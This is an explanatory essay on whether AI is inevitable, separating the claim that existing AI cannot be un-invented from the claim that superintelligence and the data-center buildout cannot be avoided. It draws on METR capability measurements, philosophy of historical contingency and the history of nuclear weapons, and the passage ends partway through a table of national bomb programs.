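# Two Claims of AI Inevitability: That AI Cannot Be Un-invented and That Superintelligence Cannot Be Avoided

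## The two claims behind "AI cannot be stopped"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do mental work, such as writing, programming and planning. Companies have improved these systems very quickly in the 2020s, and people who want governments to slow or limit that work often hear that nobody can stop AI. This reply can mean two things. One is that existing AI is here to stay. The other is that far more powerful AI, which nobody has built yet, will come whatever anyone decides, as will the enormous data centers that companies are constructing to develop it.

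People who say AI cannot be stopped disagree about what exactly is unstoppable. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the manifesto of Mechanize, a company whose founders want AI to take over entire jobs. It argues that AI agents able to replace human workers completely "will inevitably be created". (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) This is a claim about the full automation of work, which does not exist yet, and the manifesto gives no date for it. It accepts that societies may manage to delay such a technology or regulate its use, and says that only giving it up altogether seems beyond human powers.

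In 2026, Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI, addressed a different audience, American communities that want to block data centers. Bauschard writes in *The Case for Building Data Centers in Your Community* that "Nobody is going to stop AI." This sentence relies on at least three predictions, which Bauschard treats as one event: companies will build the data centers somewhere within the next ten years, they will train the largest AI systems in history, and superintelligence will arrive. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025), a critic, attributes a third version of the claim to the leaders of the technology industry. According to O'Sullivan, they present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it.

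All three versions are about the future, not about whether people could get rid of the AI they have now. But people also use "AI" to mean the chatbots on their phones, so a listener who agrees that chatbots are not going away may seem to have agreed with the three versions too.

The first claim, the weak thesis, is that people cannot un-invent AI capabilities that already exist. Un-inventing something means losing the ability to make it, so that a society would have to invent it again. The second claim, the strong thesis, is that superintelligence and the massive buildout of computing will come whatever people choose. "Weak" and "strong" refer to how much each thesis claims, not to how good the arguments for it are.

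The strong thesis has two halves, superintelligence and the buildout, meaning the current construction of data centers, chips and power supply for AI. Either could happen without the other. Companies could finish every data center they have planned and find that the models they train there still fall short of superintelligence, so evidence that the data centers are coming is not yet evidence that superintelligence is. Or a lone programmer could find a method so efficient that superintelligence needs no buildout. This second possibility is at least coherent, though Borretti dismisses it in *On Inevitability* (2026) on the ground that the leading companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move AI slightly forward.

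### Models, weights and copies

A specific example makes the difference between the weak and the strong thesis easier to see. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called gpt-oss-120b. A model is the core of a modern AI system, a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and produces an output, in this case more text. This one contains roughly 120 billion numbers, called weights, which determine the output it produces for a given input.

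Those numbers come from training, and no programmer chose them one by one. A computer runs a vast amount of text through the function, compares its prediction of each next piece of text with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the function predicts well, and further training rewards useful answers and correct solutions. All of the finished model's abilities depend on its weights.

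All this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which engineers often count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a large model uses a great many specialized chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less compute, and one high-end chip is enough to run a copy of gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. A copy is exactly as capable as the original, and its owner can run it without OpenAI's permission or computers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, added results for gpt-oss-120b to its public record on August 6, 2025. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its staff must find a suitable company hosting an open model before they can test it. Once a model is open, outsiders can keep it running even if its developer shuts down.

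METR added results for another OpenAI model, GPT-5, on the same day. GPT-5 was one of the most capable models at the time, and OpenAI kept its weights private. Users send their requests to computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can switch the model off for everyone. Companies do retire models in this way. When METR re-measured models for *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it covered only 14 of the 33 in its collection, in part because companies had withdrawn some of the others from public use.

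A withdrawal of this kind does not un-invent anything, because the company still has its methods and staff, and usually a better model. The weak thesis is therefore about capabilities, meaning what people can get AI to do, and does not require any particular model to survive. Open-weight models illustrate the thesis clearly, since nobody could track down every copy of gpt-oss-120b, but it also applies to private models.

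Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has trained such a model, so unlike with existing AI, there are no weights to publish, copy, steal or delete.

### What exists in December 2026

People disagree about how far today's AI is from superintelligence, and the most widely cited measure of progress so far comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at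 which this probability is 50%.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

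The table shows how fast the figure has risen. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's January 2026 revision. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the latest is from METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success | Source |
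|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (range 1.6 to 6.9 minutes) | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour (range 32 to 106 minutes) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes (range about 3 to 12 hours) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66 hours) | Cotra |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks | Kinniment and colleagues |

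From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a rate that increases the time horizon tenfold in a year.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. By early 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in METR's old set of tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours until it had harder ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere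 from about 12 to about 62 hours.

The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers a computer can check, while most paid work is messier. For the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that calls for judgment, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

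Tests on real office work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models, including the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from the group's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, forecasts that treat METR's trend as a measure of real work are badly off, although the capabilities shown on METR's own tasks are still real.

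AI also speeds up AI development. METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That research was not fully automated. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could do all AI research and development without people.

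Some forecasters expect that step soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably appear in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and have no human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their forecast is about what will happen if people carry on as they are. The strong thesis makes the much larger claim that the outcome will be the same even if people change course.

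Automated AI research would also not be superintelligence in itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will take over AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. METR's findings moved Davidson strongly towards an early date for the automation but only moderately towards the runaway acceleration, which he still calls "far from inevitable" because a shortage of compute for experiments might hold it back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more pessimistic about the same findings. He writes that a simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones again, less than a year away, and he expects it would go very badly. Yet he adds that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could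 stop them, so a person can believe that superintelligence is close and still reject the strong thesis.

As of December 2026, the weak thesis covers models that succeed about half the time on well-defined software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. It also covers the help AI gives AI researchers. It does not cover superintelligence or the replacement of all human workers that Barnett and colleagues foresee, because neither exists.

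### Regulating use and prohibiting construction

The distinction matters in practice because the two theses leave different laws possible. Suppose a parliament forbids banks to refuse a loan solely on the output of an AI model and requires an employee to review each refusal. The law can work even though thousands of copies of gpt-oss-120b may be in circulation, some of them on the banks' own computers, because inspectors enforce it at the bank and don't need to find the copies. Supporters of the law can fully accept the weak thesis. They can even accept the strong one, and Barnett and colleagues themselves allow that regulating use may be possible.

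*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for another kind of law, a prohibition on building superintelligence. This prohibition need not affect gpt-oss-120b or any other model now in use, so its supporters can accept the weak thesis too. They only have to deny that superintelligence will come whatever people choose. The objection that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle is plausible for gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't apply to a model that nobody has trained. Opponents may still be right that a ban would fail, but they need other reasons, for instance that some country would break it.

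Bauschard opposes a moratorium on data centers, arguing that a rejected project will simply move to the next county. This argument is about whether data centers will be built. It supports a prediction of superintelligence only if the models trained in them will turn out to be superintelligent.

What counts as already invented also changes over time. In early 2025, no model could do software tasks that take an expert a full day, and someone could still have proposed preventing AI from ever doing them. By late 2026 AI could do them, so the same proposal would have meant un-inventing something. If a company ever trains a superintelligence, the weak thesis will apply to it from that day, and a law passed afterward against building one will be too late to prevent it. This is presumably why Miotti's title includes "while we still can".

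## What "inevitable" means, and why the second claim does not follow from the first

The strong thesis concerns people's choices as well as the future. If it is true, neither a treaty against superintelligence nor anything else people could do would prevent superintelligence from being built.

An outcome is inevitable by a date if it happens by that date under every course of action open to the people concerned. So a claim of inevitability must specify the date, the people, and their options. Suppose a river is about to flood a village. The flood may be inevitable if we count only the villagers, who have nothing but sandbags, but not if we also count engineers at an upstream dam who can hold back the water.

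Most people who call AI inevitable don't say by when. Borretti complains in *On Inevitability* that the word then covers the entire future of humanity, which is long enough for almost anything to happen. Even human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive within a decade whatever anyone does would call it 10-inevitable. Without the number, people go from "it will happen someday" to "we may as well build it now", which Borretti compares to reasoning that since you will die eventually, you may as well die today.

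### Likely, irreversible, determined

An outcome can be very likely without being inevitable. Nye (2014), in *Inevitability and War*, makes this argument about the First World War. Some scholars think that if the assassin in Sarajevo had failed, another incident would have started the war, because such incidents occur regularly. Nye tests this idea by imagining that no crisis occurred until 1916. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could bring its army to the German border. That would have taken Russia two or three months in the 1890s but only eighteen days by 1910, and by 1916 new railways would have left Germany no margin. German leaders might then have been too afraid of a two-front war to back Austria. Nobody can be sure of this, but Nye is right to consider what would probably have happened if things had gone differently.

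An event is inevitable if no one can prevent it, and irreversible if no one can undo it. OpenAI could have kept the weights of gpt-oss-120b private, so their release in August 2025 was not inevitable, though it is irreversible. The weak thesis is that the invention of AI is irreversible.

People also confuse inevitability with determinism, the belief that the state of the world at one time allows only one state at any later time. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, argues that the two are almost completely independent. In a deterministic world, histories that start out slightly different sometimes drift further apart and sometimes come together again. An event is inevitable if all or nearly all the possible histories lead to it. So someone can believe that physics fixes everything people do, including whether they sign a treaty, and still believe that the treaty would make a difference.

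Finally, something that one person cannot prevent may still be avoidable. Nye quotes Edward Grey, Britain's foreign minister in 1914, who said of the First World War in 1918 that he had "come to think that no human individual could have prevented it". Grey may have been right, but several governments acting together had options that no minister had alone. Similarly, an engineer who resigns from an AI company will probably not prevent superintelligence, but that is no evidence about what ten governments could do.

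The philosopher Yemina Ben-Menahem treats inevitability as a matter of degree. *Historical contingency* (1997) proposes that an event is more necessary, and less contingent, the less sensitive it is to initial conditions. A later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. For example, if Western civilization would have developed in much the same way even after a Persian victory over the Athenians at Salamis, it was highly necessary, at least with respect to that battle.

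Bakaiev's 2019 thesis builds on this account and argues that redundant causes make an event insensitive to change. When several causes would each have been enough to produce an event, removing one changes little. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, so one company's bankruptcy would probably not decide whether it arrives, but a law that bound all of them might. *Historical Necessity* (Northcott, 2026) also defines necessity by causal sensitivity, and concludes that people can understand it only in a relative way. A claim that superintelligence is inevitable is therefore incomplete until the speaker specifies which changes would not prevent it.

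How inevitable an event looks also depends on how specifically it is described. Bakaiev points out that the First World War looks much more inevitable as "a war between European powers in the early twentieth century" than as "a war that began on July 28, 1914", since far more causes could have produced the first. "More capable AI at some point this century" is similarly vague, and everything it covers would be very hard to prevent. "Superintelligence by 2035, trained in the data centers that companies are now planning" is much easier to prevent, but an audience can come away believing it is inevitable when the speaker has defended only the vague version.

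All these comparisons involve things that did not happen. Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* that nobody can understand what it means for an action to make a difference without considering what would have happened otherwise. This limits what trends can prove. METR's graph of rising time horizons records what happened while companies were largely free to build what they liked. It supports forecasts that assume this freedom will continue, but on its own it is no evidence about what would happen if companies were restricted.

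### "Eventually" and "soon"

A made-up example shows how much the chance that superintelligence arrives depends on the date chosen. Suppose that under present policies it has a 20% chance of arriving each year until it does, and that a strict international policy would cut this to 2%. If the yearly chance is p, the chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 200 years |
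|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

If "eventually" can mean within two centuries, the claim that superintelligence will come eventually is almost certainly right under either policy. But the policy affects how likely most people alive today are to see it in the next decade. If the chance of arrival is 20% each year, the cumulative chance passes one half after a little over 3 years, compared with about 34 years if the yearly chance is 2%.

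In this example, superintelligence is very likely within ten years under present policies, but it is not inevitable. It would be inevitable only if its chance were close to 100% under every available policy, and under the strict policy its chance is 18%.

Even "eventually" depends on the yearly chance never shrinking. If the strict policy became more effective over time, so that the chance was 2% in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of superintelligence ever arriving would be about 4%. No real policy is likely to work that well, but the example shows that an event can remain possible forever and still probably never happen.

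Delaying a technology refutes some claims that it is inevitable but not others. Barnett and colleagues, who call the full automation of work inevitable, accept that societies may be able to delay it. A 30-year delay would refute the claim that full automation is inevitable within 20 years, but not a claim with no date. A 30-year delay in building superintelligence would satisfy people who want time to prepare for it, but not people who think nobody should ever build it.

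Delay can also turn into prevention if circumstances change in the meantime. In Nye's example, two more years of peace might have been enough to avert the war. But changing circumstances can also make prevention harder, since something only a few rich companies can afford to build today may be cheap in thirty years.

### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states a precise version of the idea that technologies eventually arrive, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom argues that as instruments and general understanding improve, researchers either find an indirect route to the capability a neglected technology would have provided or find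 that the direct route now takes only a tiny effort. On this view, funding decisions affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones people eventually obtain.

This is a serious reason to doubt that a ban on a single technology could last forever. A ban on superintelligence would not stop technological development as a whole. Engineers would keep improving chips and scientists would keep studying brains, and both might make superintelligence easier to build.

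But the condition means that capabilities depend on human effort, and if that effort ends, the conjecture implies nothing about what people will achieve. Bostrom also names two ways the conjecture could be false while research continues. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. A permanent and effective ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore cannot prove that such a ban is impossible, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that no such ban will last.

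The conjecture also includes no date by which a technology will arrive. Bostrom accepts that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time, or not at all. He adds that people who obtain a capability may not use it, and that the results may depend on laws, choices and the order in which technologies arrive. Delaying a technology can change that order.

Philosophers of science attach a similar condition to discoveries. Kidd (2015) discusses the view that a correct scientific result is inevitable if any other rigorous and properly resourced investigation of the same subject would have reached it. Even on this view, someone has to investigate the subject. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, extends the point to the knowledge behind an invention. Others might well have made the light bulb without Edison, but Mokyr doubts that anyone would have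 if the Western world had never discovered electricity. For superintelligence, the condition is a long and very expensive research effort, and the dispute is about whether people have to continue it.

Some people leave the condition out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible." Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* quotes the remark, which Altman knowingly adapted from Robert Oppenheimer, and replies that technology is the product of deliberate human choices. The belief that people must or will do whatever they can do is known as the technological imperative, and some versions add that they ought to. A technology has to be possible before anyone can build it, but someone must also want it, pay for it and do the work.

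### From the weak thesis to the strong one

People rarely spell out how they get from the weak thesis to the strong one. Written in steps, the popular argument is roughly this:

1. People cannot un-invent AI.
2. So nobody can stop AI.
3. Superintelligence is a kind of AI.
4. So nobody can stop superintelligence, or the data centers it requires.

Suppose that step 1 is true of the AI that exists in December 2026. Step 2 then follows if "stop" means "get rid of" and "AI" still means existing AI. But step 4 needs different meanings for both words, with "stop" meaning "prevent" and "AI" including models that nobody has trained.

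The argument from the first claim to the second is invalid because the first could be true while the second is false. This would happen if every copy of gpt-oss-120b survived, companies went on selling the models they had in December 2026, and nobody ever trained a more capable one. People would not have un-invented AI, but they would never get superintelligence. Such a world may be unlikely, but showing that takes further argument.

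Adding five premises would make the second claim follow from the first. For each premise, the last column of the table shows how superintelligence could fail to arrive if that premise were false.

| Premise | Claim | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build superintelligence by the date in question, with methods they have or will find by then. | They try and fail. |
| Convergence | Separate groups are on their way to it, so it does not depend on any one of them. | The leading group gives up and nobody takes its place. |
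| Irresistible value | The expected gains are so great that people who are able to build it will always want to. | They decide that it is a bad bargain. |
| Rivalry | Even those who would prefer that nobody built it will build it, for fear that a rival will. | The rivals agree to hold back. |
| Unenforceability | No law or treaty could restrain those who want to build it. | Inspectors find them and stop them. |

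If feasibility is false, superintelligence will not arrive by the date in question, whatever people choose. If one of the other four is false, whether it arrives depends on what people do.

Each premise has to be true under every course of action, not only the present one. American and Chinese leaders may distrust each other in 2026, but that does not establish the rivalry premise if a treaty with inspections would let them trust each other in 2030. Since the argument needs all five premises, modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80% and regards them as independent should give all five together a probability of only 33%. The premises are probably not independent, because rivals will compete for a technology of enormous value. The combined probability may therefore be higher than 33%, but it cannot exceed the 80% given to each premise.

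The claim that the buildout is inevitable needs other premises. Investors must keep paying for data centers, and builders must be able to get enough chips, electricity and land. Communities and governments must be unable to refuse permission. Demand for computing must be high enough to keep the buildout profitable. None of these premises follows from the five in the table. For example, lenders could stop lending while superintelligence was still feasible and every government still wanted it.

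*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, argues that economists have made a similar mistake. Path dependence is the influence of early and sometimes trivial events on the technologies people use later. A standard example is the victory of VHS over Beta as the format for home video recorders. The weakest claim about this example is that the two formats were equally good and chance decided between them. A stronger claim is that Beta later proved better, though the first buyers could not have known it. The strongest is that people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better and had a workable way to choose it, but ended up stuck with VHS anyway.

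Only the strongest claim describes an avoidable mistake by the market, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is very hard to establish. They object that economists use one term for all three claims, so the good evidence for the milder ones makes the strongest seem plausible too. Bouterse notes that Paul David, an economist whose work on the typewriter keyboard they criticize, disputed the link they draw between path dependence and market failure. Whoever is right about that link, the confusion they describe is real. "Nobody can stop AI" can cause the same confusion, because the obvious survival of chatbots makes a prediction about superintelligence sound equally obvious.

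### Whether anyone can build superintelligence

Feasibility is the only one of the five premises that depends more on nature and engineering than on what people want. Borretti, who wants to prevent superintelligence, still considers it feasible. The usual argument for feasibility starts from the brain, which evolution produced through small local improvements, without being able to plan ahead or easily undo mistakes. Physics also appears to allow machines that do the same work faster and more cheaply.

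Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject this case completely. They argue that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human general intelligence, is mathematically impossible, which would make superintelligence impossible too. They reason that a computer can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which mathematics can model only partially.

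Their reason is that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long run can differ from the average over all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next ends up with 0.9 times the original sum (1.5 × 0.6), a loss of about 5% a round. Over many rounds, almost every player's money shrinks toward zero, even though the average grows.

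In their account, machine learning works only if a model meets the same kinds of cases in use as in training, in roughly the same proportions. People and their surroundings keep producing cases unlike those in training, so good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

But the absence of a guarantee does not make success impossible. People have no guarantee either when they face a new situation, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that people often handle such situations well. A machine also does not need a model of the human brain to outperform it. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without such a model. Whether an AI is superintelligent depends on how well it does intellectual work, not on how closely it resembles a person.

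Landgrebe and Smith have a better answer to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because a brain is a physical system. The argument assumes that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which they say is an unproven conjecture. The simulation would also require the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. But these objections apply only to copying a brain particle by particle, which the leading AI companies are not trying to do.

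Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the test results cited as evidence of general intelligence. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for which OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026. OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorization makes a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed problems make it look worse because their tests reject correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith grant that bad tests do not prove their thesis.

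Landgrebe and Smith's thesis implies that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests with material that was absent from their training. So far the evidence is against this. They accept that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests that resist contamination. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how models cope with unfamiliar problems. Humans could solve all of its environments, while the best models then scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference between the two scores gives some support to the complaint that developers tune their systems to the tests, but even the lower score is far from the failure the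 thesis implies.

The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a more moderate position in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it will take many more key innovations and that larger language models alone will not come close. AI companies expect their models to find these innovations by programming better versions of themselves, but Newport dismisses this as an old science-fiction idea.

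That dismissal goes too far. METR estimates that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research, so AI is helping researchers look for the innovations that Newport considers missing. But nobody knows how many they still need, and Newport is right that no one has demonstrated a method for building superintelligence. It is therefore plausible that superintelligence can be built eventually, but uncertain whether it can be built in any particular decade.

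Some sceptics use the same doubts to argue against regulation. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's call for a treaty, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". But a legislature can prohibit an act that nobody has yet managed to commit. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the prohibition will have been unnecessary, and any harm it did will depend on how much useful research it blocked.

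Superintelligence could also be possible and still not arrive, even if nobody decides to stop developing AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes technological progress as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that innovations have to overcome. Growth accelerates if innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, and stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster. The paper cites a 2020 estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. AI may reverse that decline, or it may reach its own bottlenecks, such as fields where it is hard to tell good work from bad.

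People have a poor record of predicting such things from curves. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasters who expect growth to level off have also done badly. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of forecasts of accelerating growth, fitted a flattening curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

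Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who believe AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it only likely. Both groups have to assume that machines can be truly intelligent, that past patterns of progress are a guide to the future, and that growth will remain exponential. Writers who call the transformation inevitable have to be certain of all three assumptions, while the others can have some doubt about each.

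If AI progress stalled for technical reasons, the strong thesis would be false, but that would not show whether people can stop AI on purpose. Newport and Miotti both reject the strong thesis, but for different reasons, and one reason could be right even if the other is wrong. Newport thinks the companies cannot build superintelligence, while Miotti thinks governments can prevent them from doing so.

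### Options that expire

The weak thesis covers more capabilities every year, because people cannot un-invent a capability once they have developed it. They can choose never to develop it only while it does not yet exist.

The strong thesis could therefore be false now and become true later, because whether an outcome is inevitable depends on the options people still have. In December 2026, governments can still try to prevent the training of a model that does all AI research without human help. If a company trains one in 2028, they will have lost that option. To prevent superintelligence, they would then have to stop people from using an existing model, which would probably be harder, especially if its weights were public. Bouterse similarly writes that, if science is contingent, its content in 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because scientists had by then passed by many paths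 that were once open.

Options can also open up. Nye compares the years before 1914 to a funnel that narrowed as events closed off choices but sometimes widened again. In 1898 the most likely war in Europe was between Britain and France, but six years later the two countries formed an entente. In 1910 Germany sought better relations with Britain, and the British hinted that they would stay out of a European war if Germany limited its navy. Governments could create more options for AI too, for instance by agreeing to inspections that let each check what the others are training. Such a treaty could not recall weights that a company had already published, but it could give governments a way to prevent the next model.

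## Whether a technology can be un-invented

The atomic bomb is the standard example of an invention that people can never take back. But the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would be un-invented "in an important (though qualified) sense". If they are right, the weak thesis needs more defense than it usually gets.

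A technology like the nuclear bomb consists of several things that people can lose or give up separately. These include published knowledge, such as the nuclear physics in textbooks, and tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by practice without fully writing it down. They also include the bombs themselves and their use. A country that takes its bombs apart but keeps its designers and factories can soon build more. A country whose designers have all died may still own bombs that it can use but not replace. A country may also know everything needed to build a bomb and never build one.

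Strictly speaking, un-invention mainly concerns the two kinds of knowledge. But people who say that nobody can un-invent the bomb often mean that nobody can get rid of the existing bombs or stop governments from relying on them. Those are different claims and need different evidence.

Published knowledge is the hardest of the four to lose. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how the US government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, drew attention to the article, and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. By the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book could discuss bomb design in detail. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics will not vanish short of a social catastrophe. Their case is about tacit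 knowledge, which they compare to riding a bicycle. Most people can do it but few can explain it, and nobody teaches it with a list of instructions.

### The case for un-inventing the bomb

The argument is that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as published knowledge. People lose skills they don't practice, and a skill that nobody passes on disappears with the last person who had it. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, even engineers with all the old documents would have to relearn much of the work, and in principle this could be as hard as it was the first time.

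Most of the evidence concerns the first step. The physicist Robert Serber's five lectures in April 1943 to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, show that the basic idea was already in place. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had warned a friend against joining the laboratory because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once someone had produced the plutonium. The first plan was for about 40 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

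Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from practical problems the physicists had underestimated. They had planned to use a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. They switched to implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosives squeezes a core from all sides at once. Workers had to cast the explosives without cracks or bubbles and set them off at every point almost simultaneously. In eighteen months they supplied more than 20,000 castings for test implosions and rejected many more.

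This history shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that other experts, such as metallurgists, could already have written down the missing knowledge. They therefore also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured explosive power came within 25% of it. They used their judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust. One designer had tried and failed to write a classified textbook of weapons design. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones.

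Designers who wanted to continue nuclear testing had a reason to stress how much their experience mattered, but the minority at the laboratories who favored a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, where small errors are far more serious than in a large, simple bomb.

The history of later bomb programs comes closer to testing whether documents are enough. If they were, a country that had them should have been able to build the bomb much faster than the Americans did. The dates are from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

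| Program | Work began | First test | Years | Attempt to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes, from a spy's documents |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes, with veterans of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No |

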